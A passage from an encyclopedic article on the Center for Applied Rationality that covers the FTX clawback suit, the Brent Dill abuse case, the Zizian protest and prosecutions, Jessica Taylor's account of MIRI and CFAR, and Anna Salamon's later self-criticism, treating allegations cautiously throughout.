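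This arrangement drew CFAR into the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. On 13 May 2024 FTX and several related companies sued CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC and the FTX Foundation in the Delaware bankruptcy court, as recorded in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). They sought to recover what bankruptcy law calls fraudulent transfers. The law lets a failed company recover certain payments it made in the two years before its bankruptcy, even if the recipient did nothing dishonest.

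A hostile commentary relaying *Guardian* reporting, stored on Longterm Wiki, puts FTX's claim against CFAR at $4.9 million, made up of a $2 million grant in March 2022 and a further $2.9 million in 14 transfers up to October. FTX's filings called a $1 million deposit for the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley an unpaid loan, according to the commentary, which also accuses CFAR of repeatedly ignoring FTX's attempts to recover the money.

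Lightcone disputed much of this. It put the grants at about $4 million and said it had spent almost all of the money before the collapse on work FTX wanted to support. Most of that went to its offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, according to Lightcone. It said the $1 million deposit had been with an escrow company and had never belonged to Lightcone. It also said it had offered FTX a large part of its assets and cash to settle, and that FTX had refused without a counter-offer.

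On 21 June 2024 the two sides agreed to give CFAR and the Lightcone companies more time to respond to the complaint. The court had not yet ruled on whether the defendants owed FTX anything.

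## Two public conflicts in 2018 and 2019

CFAR held no fundraiser in 2018 because of a dispute about Brent Dill, a member of the Berkeley rationalist community whom several people had publicly accused of abuse. In November 2019, four masked people protested at a CFAR alumni reunion. Prosecutors have since charged people from the group around the protesters with murder. Both episodes raised the question of whether CFAR's culture left it vulnerable to dangerous people, or even helped produce them.

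### Brent Dill at CFAR's events

Dill first commented on LessWrong in 2012, and two years later he joined a shared rationalist house in Berkeley. In March 2019 CFAR published a long account of its dealings with him, which lists at least ten events he took part in. He was a guest at two workshops and a volunteer or contractor at three other programmes, including the MIRI summer fellows programme of 2015. He also went to two alumni reunions and at least three parties after workshops.

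Some of the staff became friends with Dill, who said he sought out these friendships to raise his social standing. He told several staff members that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", and most of them took this as an unwanted offer of help. Many of the staff, including some of his friends, thought at times that he was manipulative or unethical, and they kept him away from a number of events, deciding case by case. Nobody searched online for his older writings. CFAR later thought such a search might have shown that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

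In 2017 CFAR let Dill help at its European summer camp for high-school students. He invited a student, who was a minor, to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission. Other staff members stepped in, and by then the student had decided not to go. The student does not believe the episode harmed them. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but still did not ban him from its other events, which it later considered a mistake. It parted ways with the employee in November 2018, partly because of the incident.

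### The disputes council

In 2017 CFAR had appointed a panel, the Alumni Community Disputes Council, to deal with complaints about people in its community. The council had three unpaid members, one of whom worked for CFAR, and it could recommend that CFAR exclude someone from its events. In January 2018 one of Dill's former partners brought allegations of abuse to the council. In April the council advised against banning Dill. Tim Telleen-Lawton, who had become executive director that February, and Anna Salamon followed the advice. Dill came to at least two parties after the complaint.

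Telleen-Lawton and Salamon did not know what the complaint was about. To protect people's privacy, the council had left the allegations out of its report and given only a general summary that did not mention abuse. CFAR later wrote that this summary repeated Dill's usual stories about himself almost word for word and largely read like "a pro-Brent press release", and that its leaders should have noticed this. But without the allegations, they had only the summary's tone to judge by and could not check the council's judgement.

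In September 2018 three posts on the website Medium made allegations against Dill public. The council replied with an email to a number of people in the community. Two days later, on 21 September, CFAR issued a statement that criticised the email on three grounds:

- It named the person who had complained in confidence.
- It made the answer to a narrow question, whether CFAR should ban Dill on the information available, look like a verdict on him or on the credibility of all his accusers.
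- It claimed that the council had known everything in the posts when it made its decision, which was untrue.

CFAR's account of March 2019 is more precise on the last point. The complaint had included most of the first post, but not what was in the other two. The council had therefore withheld serious allegations from the two people who had to act on them. It then revealed the accuser's name to people who didn't need to know it.

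CFAR disbanded the council in the September statement, saying the council could no longer serve its intended purpose. It also banned Dill until a better process could review the council's recommendation. It called the ban a precaution that would suit any such allegation, "proven or not", and not a judgement of him. It apologised to those involved and wrote that CFAR, not the volunteers, was at fault for any lack of resources and supervision.

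### What CFAR admitted

Six months later CFAR wrote that it considered the allegations credible, and that it believed Dill had routinely manipulated people and had abused at least two partners physically, sexually and emotionally. This is CFAR's opinion, not a court's finding. In *Brent Dill*, defenderofthebasic, a pseudonymous blogger who knows Dill, rejects it and calls the monstrous version of him "literally a made up story" that nobody has bothered to check. An acquaintance's good opinion is weak evidence of how someone treated his partners years before. The point about checking is stronger, because CFAR's account mentions the posts and the many personal stories that people shared afterwards, but describes no new investigation.

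CFAR wrote mainly about its own conduct. It said that it had seen enough to suspect Dill might be harmful long before the posts appeared, and that it should have looked into this explicitly. It had probably made him seem more respectable by letting him attend and help at events. It thought its actions had caused "significant harm in expectation", meaning that they had created a serious risk whether or not anyone was hurt. CFAR knew of no serious harm from its dealings with Dill, but it would not have been surprised to learn of some, because many people had told the staff that they met him at a CFAR event or trusted him more because they saw him at one.

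Several people who read a draft of the letter advised CFAR not to publish it, because its length and detail might suggest that CFAR felt largely responsible for what Dill had done. CFAR wrote in the letter that it did not believe it was. An organisation has little reason to invent its own mistakes, so the letter is good evidence for the mistakes it describes. It is weaker evidence that most staff were "wholly unaware" of the abuse allegations before they became public, since that claim favours CFAR.

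CFAR gave two main explanations. One was that staff had not thought of protecting guests as a core part of their work. They had spent a lot of time on the curriculum and running the organisation, but little on vetting guests and volunteers. CFAR said it had since made it easier for staff to object to an invitation.

The other explanation was that Dill had manipulated the staff themselves, partly by persuading them to ignore their gut reactions to him. This was an uncomfortable discovery for an organisation whose classes teach people to consult such reactions. Staff sometimes did act on their unease, but a person who felt uneasy could only keep him out of one event, and nobody had the job of asking why so many colleagues felt the same.

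CFAR concluded that it had undervalued procedures that still work when somebody is manipulating the people who follow them. For example, the council had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners. With a single complaint, a panel often has only one person's word against another's, whereas similar accounts from several partners would be much harder to explain away. Such a policy protects people even if the panel's members are poor judges of character, so it depends less on the individual judgement that CFAR had spent six years trying to improve.

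### The cost

Skipping the fundraiser left CFAR short of money. The two grants of $150,000 it received in 2019 replaced only about two-fifths of what its last fundraiser had brought in. The next fundraiser, in the winter of 2019–2020, met its target but raised much less than the last one, and only about a third of the $650,000 that Timelines gives as its stretch goal. The Dill case may have put some donors off, but CFAR had also lost senior staff by then, so nobody can say how much of the drop the case caused.

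Duncan Sabien went part-time at CFAR in the autumn of 2018 and had stopped working there by April 2019. Timelines records that his response to the Dill affair attracted controversy around the time he went part-time, and that CFAR's leaders said his departure was unrelated.

### The protest at Westminster Woods

On 15 November 2019, CFAR's alumni were to hold a reunion at Westminster Woods, a camp on the Bohemian Highway in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. Four people wearing Guy Fawkes masks came to protest. Timelines names them as Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, Gwen Danielson, Emma Borhanian and Alexander Leatham. They frightened some children nearby. The police sent SWAT teams, closed miles of the highway and arrested all four on suspicion of barricading the site. Officers described them as uncooperative and incoherent. The reunion resumed the next day.

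The protesters came from a splinter group of the rationalist movement, and their protest followed months of accusations against CFAR's leaders. A month later, LaSota and Danielson joined the LessWrong discussion where CFAR's staff were answering questions from the public. LessWrong banned both from commenting because of their hostility.

The journalist Evan Ratliff quoted the group's flyers in *Wired* in February 2025. The group alleged that CFAR's leader "discriminates against trans women" and that CFAR had failed to develop many new mental techniques. It also alleged that MIRI had "paid out blackmail (using donor funds)" to suppress accusations of sexual misconduct, and objected that MIRI's plans for a human-friendly AI seemed to leave out other animals. The claims about discrimination and blackmail are serious accusations, and a flyer is not evidence for them. The complaint about techniques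 resembles what friendlier critics had said about CFAR's results.

Pete Michaud, CFAR's executive director until February 2018, responded on Facebook in December 2019 with a "full throated, shameless defense" of Salamon against accusations he called untrue and ungrounded. He described her as his friend and colleague, so he was loyal to her and knew something of her conduct, but he was not an independent reviewer.

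### Later deaths and the court cases

Outsiders call LaSota's circle the Zizians. In court filings, her lawyers say she does not use the term and deny that she and her friends formed a cult. The press links six deaths to the group, including those of two members. According to The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*, the deaths began in 2022, when a member died during an attack on a landlord in California. Later that year, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania. The landlord was killed in January 2025. Three days later, the border agent David Maland and a member of the group, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout on a Vermont highway.

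None of the members' cases had gone to trial by February 2026, when seven of them were in jail in three states, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The later news is also of charges and not convictions:

- **Vermont.** Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. In July 2026 the defence questioned the accuracy of the officers' accounts, as Keays (2026) reported in *‘Substantial concerns’*. The court held its first hearing in more than a year on 28 September and set the next for 23 November, according to Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.
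- **Pennsylvania.** Prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 with murdering her parents, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). She denies it, and has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.
- **California.** In January 2026 two members were awaiting trial over the 2022 attack, and a third faced a charge of killing the landlord.
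- **Maryland.** LaSota faces a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive. On 12 November 2026 came the news that she would represent herself, which Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings. Both facts appear in a very hostile article by Ngo, in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, which had no motive to help her.

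### Did CFAR help to produce the group?

CFAR's combination of mental techniques and very high stakes may have helped create the Zizians. The flyers offer some support for this, because they show that the protesters shared assumptions with the people they were attacking. The protesters complained that CFAR had invented too few mental techniques, which suggests they thought such techniques were useful. They also objected to MIRI's neglect of animals, which matters much more if MIRI's AI might one day run the world.

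There is also a plausible way it could have happened. CFAR encouraged guests to re-examine their habits and beliefs in a house full of people doing the same, many of whom thought humanity's survival was at risk. Salamon had noticed in 2019 that some people who took AI seriously began to wonder whether ordinary morality still applied. A person who distrusts her instincts and believes that everything is at stake has less reason to hold back from doing something extreme. Dill's influence over the staff suggests that experience with the techniques does not protect people from manipulation. CFAR suspected that "larger cultural assumptions" had contributed to its lack of safeguards. Similar concerns came up in the dispute over mental health after Jessica Taylor's 2021 account, and in Salamon's later worry that habits of deference help cult leaders.

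This shows how CFAR could have contributed, but not that it did. In the Dill case, staff trusted someone too easily, which is very different from guests becoming violent. Reporters describe the Zizians as sharing radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity as well as AI, while CFAR's handbook covers planning, habits and disagreement. The Zizians also regarded CFAR as an opponent, so they were at least not following its lead.

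The other reading is that any large, open community will contain a few dangerous people. CFAR reported 909 workshop alumni on its website in July 2017, and the wider rationalist community, which anyone could join by commenting on a website, was larger. If one person in a thousand were dangerous, a community of 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a community of 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. The Dill case fits this reading fairly well, because if earlier communities had indeed expelled him, the trouble began before he met CFAR.

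It fits the Zizians less well. On the same assumption, the chance that a community of 1,000 contains seven or more dangerous people is below one in 10,000. The calculation treats each person as independent of the others, but these people knew one another and shared unusual beliefs. If the charges are true, something must have brought them together or changed them.

That could have happened even if CFAR's classes played no part. A community that attracts people with intense and uncommon views helps them find each other, and a small group that withdraws from everyone else can then radicalise its members. CFAR would have contributed by helping to build the community, much as it could help MIRI find able researchers without making them better researchers. Showing that the training itself did harm would again require comparing attendees with similar people who never attended, and even that would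 prove little with only one such group.

The rationalist community probably brought these people together and gave them some of their ideas, but no evidence so far shows that CFAR's techniques made any of them violent. Organisers of such a community still need to take precautions. If a few dangerous people are bound to turn up, checking volunteers is an ordinary part of running a camp for teenagers, and CFAR admitted in 2019 that it had not done this properly.

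## Jessica Taylor's 2021 account and the dispute over mental health

Jessica Taylor was one of the MIRI researchers in CFAR's January 2017 case studies. That October she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She described what she thought had led to this in a 2021 LessWrong post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*.

Taylor was responding to Zoe Curzi's recent account of psychological harm at Leverage Research, another ambitious Bay Area group. One commentator had replied to Curzi that established rationalist communities had norms that prevented such things, and that trouble usually came from isolated splinter groups with a strong leader. Taylor thought this "definitely false". She wrote that most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019. She did not think "cult"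 was a useful word for any of these groups, because ordinary companies often damage their employees too. She did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google.

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to June 2017. She knew CFAR through its events and her friends, not as an employee. She therefore experienced MIRI's rules firsthand, but often relies on other people's accounts of what happened inside CFAR.

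### Secrecy at MIRI

In early 2017 leaders at both organisations began to expect human-level AI sooner, and Taylor says MIRI then became very secretive. Its managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since anybody with a secret project might have to admit it. Researchers were to talk to Nate Soares instead, and he would put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. People discouraged her, arguing that advanced AI would arrive earlier if rationalists discussed the subject openly.

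She experienced all this herself, and it fits MIRI's 2018 announcement that it would keep its research private by default. Her explanation is less certain. In a December 2021 follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (infohazards are information that could do harm if it spread), she argued that the rules made more sense if managers suspected researchers of bad motives. She also passed on a friend's opinion that keeping people from talking to each other is a standard cult technique. One commenter replied that cults do this to stop members comparing notes about how they are treated, whereas MIRI restricted only talk about research.

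The commenter was right about the difference, but it does not resolve Taylor's main complaint. She said that MIRI asked employees and donors to accept extraordinary claims about its importance while withholding the information they needed to judge both those claims and the secrecy, which would leave a researcher relying on her managers' word.

Her clearest example is a conversation with Soares. As she remembers it, he told her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI probably already existed, and encouraged her to work out how to assemble them. She had a master's degree from Stanford, where she had studied machine learning, and found the task absurdly beyond her. She concluded that he was asking her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge as a condition of joining an inner circle. Soares answered that he had not meant to say the pieces probably existed, and had not expected either of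 them to produce a working design. Taylor added his correction to the post but still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

Soares had already replied to the October post. He believed Taylor was reporting her memories truthfully, but he recognised some of the conversations and felt she had misunderstood him. He recalled that they had regularly miscommunicated before she left. He kept his reply short because he worried that a former employer who answers criticism may discourage others from speaking. Their accounts are compatible if he tended to speak loosely about huge and frightening possibilities and she took him literally because he was her boss.

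Taylor also described "paranoid fantasies" that a MIRI executive would assassinate her. In October she called this a cognitive error and said she would have bet strongly against it. In December she wrote that she had had reason to fear for her life. This is the weakest of her claims about MIRI, since she based it on a rumour from a Google employee about discussions she had never heard herself.

### Feeling responsible for the world

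According to Taylor, leaders at MIRI thought human-level AI would probably arrive in less than 20 years, and several people said the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. MIRI's researchers were supposed to be ahead of everyone else partly because they were "actually trying". Taylor gradually came to feel that other people would not solve the alignment problem and that it was uniquely her job to solve it.

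When Taylor doubted that AI would come so soon, someone in the community told her she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at reasoning about reasoning. She later added that Yudkowsky would have rejected this argument. She worried for months that criticising the institutions, or even thinking along certain lines, might ruin humanity's chances. During her breakdown she believed she could destroy everything through subtle movements of her mind. She thinks this was an unsurprising result of spending more than a year among people who told her a blog post could help end the world.

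In the October post, Taylor also wrote that Soares often talked about the need for a plan to save the world. In one example, a limited AI would design nanotechnology, which would be used to create a computer emulation of a human and let a small group take control. Soares replied that this was his best concrete idea at the time, that he had little confidence in it, and that when he said "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor linked to his clarification and said she had never meant to present the plan as fixed.

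In December she put more weight on scenarios in which a badly designed AI tortures enormous numbers of people. MIRI considered these unlikely but bad enough to matter, and she was expected to think about AI strategy, so she regarded thinking about them as part of her job. A commenter doubted that anybody at MIRI had asked her to imagine torture in detail. Taylor's claim does not require that anybody did, because a conscientious person may imagine it without being asked. She also wrote that her job had not made a breakdown inevitable and that she was tracing causes, not assigning blame.

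MIRI's staff sincerely believed that advanced AI could kill everyone, and if they were right, a few researchers might have mattered a great deal. The belief does not show that anyone manipulated Taylor, but it could still have put her under severe strain. Salamon described a similar strain in 2025, writing for CFAR that some people felt their lives would not matter unless they kept working at CFAR, MIRI or a similar place. She wrote that they feared losing a job even when it was so painful or difficult that most people would have left.

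### Debugging

Rationalists use "debugging" for a conversation in which one person helps another find and fix a problem in how they think or behave, often with CFAR's techniques. Taylor thought she had learned a lot from observing her own mind and did not object to most of the techniques, but she objected to the relationships in which people used them. Senior people debugged junior ones, who could not easily do the same in return. Therapists limit this problem by treating strangers, but in Taylor's circle a debugger might also be a friend, a colleague or someone with influence over the other person's career.

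Taylor wrote that Salamon, then head of CFAR, did much of the debugging. Ben Hoffman, a friend of Taylor's and a critic of effective altruism, had remarked that every conversation with Salamon turned into a debugging session, and Taylor had the same impression. She had heard, but not seen for herself, that CFAR's staff mixed debugging with discussions about conflicts at work, which could end with somebody leaving. She inferred that CFAR's employees had a financial reason to debug people, because teaching was their job.

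Taylor had once asked a CFAR instructor whether the idea was to improve yourself psychologically until you became Elon Musk, and he had said yes. Salamon replied that this was some people's plan, but that people generally accepted others who did not change themselves. Taylor added this correction to her account, along with Duncan Sabien's estimate that CFAR had little to do with the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist-inspired training centre. She had earlier suggested a significant overlap in people between the two.

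In a reply that Taylor quotes in *Occupational Infohazards*, Salamon wrote that she had chosen what to say in a way that was "more manipulative than I let on", though she had not said things she believed false. She also admitted withholding information to keep more control over CFAR's plans. In 2025 she added that she had harmed people by trying to engage with parts of their minds that were not ready for outside pressure. She said most of them were not guests at mainline workshops, and she denied that CFAR had neglected its basic duties towards participants.

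This makes debugging the best supported of Taylor's complaints about CFAR. The person she mainly described has confirmed that such conversations sometimes did harm, although he or she and Taylor disagree about the extent of the problem. Other allegations have less support. A commenter using the name PhoenixFriend described life at CFAR as much darker, with staff who looked down on outsiders. People who had worked there said this did not match their experience, and one had grown closer to friends and family outside the community during those years.

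### The breakdowns

Taylor's own breakdown began in the autumn of 2017, three or four months after she left MIRI. She took a psychedelic drug, partly hoping to fix several deep problems at once, and then lost three nights of sleep. Friends looked after her at home for about a week. She became catatonic, spent one to two weeks in hospital and two more in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months.

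Taylor knew of at least three other people close to MIRI and CFAR who had gone into psychiatric institutions. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and another had done short-term work with it. A man who had attended several CFAR events, including a fairly exclusive one on AI, had become very paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and taken her car. She also mentioned two suicides connected with the Zizians.

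Taylor acknowledged that it was hard to hold either organisation responsible for people who mostly didn't work there. But she thought the surrounding community had made matters worse by treating strange experiences as something people shouldn't talk about. Several people, including the man who took the car, had feared that somebody had planted a hostile process or "demon" in their minds. Taylor did not believe in demons, but she thought people can influence each other in ways they don't notice, and that someone with such fears is better off discussing them with friends than being called crazy. She thought Leverage had handled this better.

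The writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander disagreed. He thought people at MIRI had been right to worry and, as far as he could tell, right to suggest ordinary medical treatment. Taylor at first accused him of treating any talk of auras and demons as a psychiatric emergency, which she said would let doctors enforce the opinions of a small community. He explained that he had meant psychosis itself, and that such talk might be a symptom of it. She noted her mistake in her post.

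In December she went further and wrote that people had covered up the causes of deaths in the community. Her main evidence was that Ziz had made her promise secrecy before telling her about one of the suicides, and that few people discussed either death. A critic pointed out that if anyone had concealed the first death, it was Ziz's circle, and that most people avoid talking about suicide even when there is no conspiracy. Such silence is weak evidence of a cover-up, but it can still leave a community ignorant of a danger, which was part of what troubled her.

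### Michael Vassar's disputed role

In his comment, Alexander also offered a rival explanation for the breakdowns. He wrote that Taylor had left out her connection with Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI years earlier and had since become one of its critics. He alleged that Vassar and his friends persuaded people that society was hopelessly corrupt, made them paranoid about MIRI and CFAR, and encouraged them to take drugs. According to Alexander, the group regarded borderline psychosis as a success and discouraged treatment when it became severe. He said that most, perhaps all, of the people in Taylor's examples had been involved with Vassar's group or the Zizians.

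Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of his points and that, as a psychiatrist, he was biased. He also said that Vassar had always been kind to him and did not cause breakdowns on purpose. Readers found the comment persuasive. Taylor's post had a score of more than 200 before the comment appeared and 61 by December, when the comment stood at 382. Yudkowsky was among those who called Taylor's omission a large oversight.

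Vassar disputed the account when Alexander spoke to him, and Alexander added an update. They agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalists' social network, and that Vassar had influenced some of the people in it, although he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread, which Vassar denied.

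Taylor answered the allegations one by one in *Occupational Infohazards*:

- **Drugs.** She had tried psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, though she agreed that he thought they could help people grow. A friend of his confirmed that Vassar had recommended cannabis and psilocybin to him, which he refused. Another acquaintance who had been psychotic blamed her own casual drug use and said that Vassar had told her off for it.
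- **Psychosis as success.** In October 2017 Vassar sent a message asking about the details of Taylor's breakdown, and wrote, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." She granted that he saw some intellectual value in milder states.
- **Treatment.** Her friends had been in touch with Vassar when they decided to send her to a psychiatric institution. But he had also suggested a medicine for her sleep that made the psychosis worse, and she thought he might have foreseen this if he had considered it more carefully.
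- **Who was affected.** She had heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic without having talked much with Vassar or Ziz.

Taylor guessed, with great uncertainty, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had. She thought the circumstances mattered more than any of them.

Taylor had written that Soares complained about Vassar distracting MIRI's employees, but she corrected this after Soares said he had been talking about someone else. She could no longer remember who had told her it was Vassar. She also recalled Salamon objecting that Vassar was making a colleague think less of Yudkowsky, which would leave the community unsure who its leaders were. Salamon later said she had instead been worried that Vassar only ever lowered people's opinions. Taylor acknowledged this explanation but stood by her account of how the objection had sounded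 at the time.

Vassar's presence around several breakdowns could have innocent explanations. The friend who had refused the drugs said that Vassar sought out people with an unusual temperament that psychologists call psychoticism. If so, more of his acquaintances than usual would become ill even if he never influenced anyone. A similar selection effect could make CFAR's training look effective because of how it chose its guests. Another commenter had seen Vassar help several people through crises that ended well and that nobody heard about. If he often helped in emergencies, he would also be present at more of the ones that ended badly.

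The same caution applies to Taylor's case against MIRI, which hired people willing to think for years about unlikely catastrophes. Comparing the two explanations would require knowing how many people worked at MIRI, talked to Vassar, took psychedelics or did all three, and how many in each group stayed well. Nobody in the dispute had those numbers. Many of those involved belonged to more than one group, so even a complete count might not separate the causes.

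Taylor argued that if Vassar could make people psychotic by talking to them, the fears at Leverage about harmful mental influence were not so silly. Alexander agreed that this was awkward for his position, but said he would rather be somewhat inconsistent for now than force his opinions into a tidy theory that might be wrong.

### Accounts from outside LessWrong

*The Real Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession* (Huet, 2023), a Bloomberg article, has since brought some of these concerns to a wider audience. It begins with Sonia Joseph, who discovered Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story when she was 14. So many rationalists found the community through that story that her example is weak evidence about CFAR. In March 2023, readers on the EA Forum discussed the article under a title about abuse in the rationalist community.

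In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan, a member of the community, counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Two of them thought they were dealing with demons. Such groups are surprising in a movement that formed around essays on clear thinking. Brennan's count partly supports the commentator whom Taylor contradicted in 2021, because it places the strangest behaviour in small groups. Taylor would reply that these groups split off from institutions that had already taught their members to distrust ordinary opinion and to expect a catastrophe.

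### Episodes at CFAR's workshops

Taylor was mainly writing about a job and a social circle, but Salamon has given figures for the workshops. In a discussion of CFAR's plans to resume them in 2025, she said that about 1,800 people had attended events of at least four and a half days, and that she knew of two who had a full manic or psychotic episode during an event or shortly afterwards. One was an early participant who had previously had a milder episode after reading the Sequences. The other, who attended in about 2018, took cannabis during an exercise on trying things outside one's comfort zone. Another guest had supplied the cannabis without the staff's knowledge. The participant may also have had a milder episode before.

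Two in 1,800 is 0.11 per cent, or one guest in 900. For comparison, a meta-analysis by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2019, found about 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year. If "shortly afterwards" means within a month, CFAR's guests were at risk for a total of 150 years (1,800 × 1/12). At the published rate, that would produce 0.04 cases:

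150 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 0.04

CFAR's two cases are about fifty times the expected 0.04. If that estimate were correct, two or more cases would occur by chance only about once in 1,300 times.

However, the two rates measure different things. The published rate counts new diagnoses of psychotic disorders in the whole adult population. Salamon counted any episode of mania or psychosis, including in people who had had trouble before, and many of CFAR's guests were in their twenties, when these illnesses often begin. If these differences made the proper rate ten times higher, the expected number of cases would be 0.4, and chance alone would produce two or more about 6 per cent of the time. Counting two months instead of one would raise the expected number again. But Salamon could count only the cases she knew about, and the true number could be higher, since a guest who became ill at home three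 weeks later might never have told CFAR.

Salamon suggested a better comparison, with people whom CFAR had accepted and who had committed to coming but had not yet attended. She knew of one who had a manic or psychotic episode and gave it as the reason for cancelling. They resemble the guests much more closely than the general population does, since they had chosen the same workshop. But she did not say how many there were or how long they usually waited, so nobody can calculate a rate. CFAR would also not have heard about an episode in someone who cancelled without explaining why.

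Even with that information, three episodes are too few to show whether workshops raise the risk. If the waiting period and the period after a workshop were equally long and equally risky, at least two of the three would fall after the workshop half the time. The figures are consistent with workshops adding no risk and with workshops multiplying it several times. They suggest that full episodes soon after a workshop were rare, but they don't measure the risk of spending years in the community. Taylor's own breakdown is not one of the two episodes counted after a workshop.

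Salamon did not claim that the numbers showed the workshops to be safe. She said that people who run meditation retreats and other psychological courses had also seen occasional episodes, and that sudden life changes can trigger them too. She suspected that mania and psychosis often begin when a mind tries to reorganise itself. If so, the workshops could be risky for a few people because they lead guests to rethink their habits and plans within a few days, which CFAR valued. CFAR now advises anyone with a history of mania or psychosis to stay away or consult a psychiatrist first, and asks guests not to bring cannabis or other recreational drugs.

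A commenter named Adele found this inadequate. She argued that psychosis is an inability to tell what is real and rationality is largely skill at telling what is real, so a successful workshop ought to help people prone to psychosis. Another participant compared CFAR's techniques to powerful software that lets experts do more but can break a beginner's computer. He thought rationalists had too often attempted radical things before mastering the basics, and said he would start with the basics if he worked on rationality again.

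## Anna Salamon's later criticism of her own work

Anna Salamon came to share some of her critics' objections. In 2020, the year CFAR stopped its regular workshops, she had what she later called "something of an existential crisis". In December 2025 she wrote for CFAR that she could no longer run the old workshops herself, though she could probably cheer for somebody else who did.

In three LessWrong posts from 2022 and in that December 2025 post, Salamon set out what she had come to reject. *Narrative Syncing* describes statements that look like information but serve to align a group on a shared story. In *Comment reply* she tries to explain why CFAR did not get further with its art of rationality. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (18 July 2022) is about working under urgency. A footnote she wrote for CFAR in September 2025 connects the three. In it, she says she had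 become worried that her efforts at CFAR and her recruiting for MIRI relied too much on getting large numbers of people to think in step, and that she thought fear and urgency had contributed. She was not satisfied with either of the first two posts and labelled *Comment reply* "personal guesswork".

### Career advice as a test of membership

Some narrative syncing is harmless. For example, a child who announces that the sand is lava is setting the rules of a game, and nobody takes the statement literally. Narrative syncing becomes a problem when listeners mistake it for a description of the world.

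Salamon's main example in *Narrative Syncing* is "Alec", a composite of several guests at the AIRCS workshops. Alec asks which careers he should consider if he wants to help with AI risk. In one version, she truthfully tells him that her own ideas are confused and that she knows of no ready-made career that reliably helps. He becomes frustrated and wonders aloud why he signed up. In the other, she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and then apply to safety organisations, which leaves him content but makes her feel "vaguely dirty".

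Salamon later concluded that Alec had really been asking which careers would make her, MIRI and the effective altruists regard him as a committed member of the group. Her second answer told him what the group expected of its members, but it sounded like a prediction about what would reduce the danger from AI. Alec might plan ten years of his life around that prediction. Other guests who doubted it would also be challenging the group, so they might keep quiet. Salamon had made the confusion worse because, elsewhere in the same workshop, she helped decide who belonged to the group.

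One reader objected that the two kinds of answer usually coincide. A newcomer who follows the advice of the players at a go club will become both a better player and more like a member. This is true of go, where players find out every evening whether they have improved. Alec had no similar way to find out whether studying machine learning had made the world safer, so the advice could become very wrong before anyone noticed.

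CFAR's fundraising had a similar fault. In the comments on *Comment reply*, a reader judged CFAR by how well it had brought rationality to the masses. Salamon answered that it had always focused on fairly small groups who might do a lot of good. She admitted that its name and fundraising appeals had suggested otherwise. She had not corrected this, she said, because people liked CFAR and gave it money when it sounded as if it would do everything.

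### Urgency and the choice of guests

In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, Salamon argues that the right response to an emergency depends on how long it will last and how well people understand it. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but not someone who has a year. A person who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what she needs, so she may do well to take a dull job with long hours that leave her no energy for anything else. If she did not know what would save the house, she would do better to stay healthy, curious and on good terms with her friends.

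Salamon thought AI risk was of the second kind. She would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period were two years away or more than thirty, and she believed that nobody had an accurate picture of how to make AI safe. Yet she kept meeting people who were wearing themselves out, some of them on machine-learning internships that she thought hardly justified it. Many had told her that effective altruism or AI safety had left them unable to keep up a serious hobby. She did not count these cases or compare them with burnout in other demanding jobs.

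In the December 2025 post for CFAR, Salamon wrote that she herself had judged guests mainly by their possible use to AI safety and had been too tired to take an interest in much else. If a guest built boats and had an unusual way of finding faults in a design, the staff might have learned something about reasoning from him. But by Salamon's account, she would hardly have noticed, and she would have been less likely to invite him back.

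Other guests could see who received attention. Salamon thinks that she and other leaders passed their narrow standard on to the alumni, who became narrower too. She contrasts them with the people who commented on Overcoming Bias and went to its meetups between 2007 and 2011. She remembers those commenters arguing broadly and deeply without becoming a school of thought. If she was right that nobody knew how to make AI safe, this selection was a mistake even for the purpose of AI safety, because nobody could know that the boatbuilder's skill would be useless.

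### Working on guests instead of listening to them

Many guests wanted CFAR to make them more rational, and therefore more useful as effective altruists, and some staff wanted them there for the same reason. Salamon now objects that the staff set out to change people without being equally open to change themselves. An instructor who has a plan for a guest and little attention to spare will miss whatever the guest has noticed that doesn't fit the plan. She gives the example of exercises in which guests took turns helping each other with their problems, which left many participants at the old workshops feeling hurried, jostled or even attacked.

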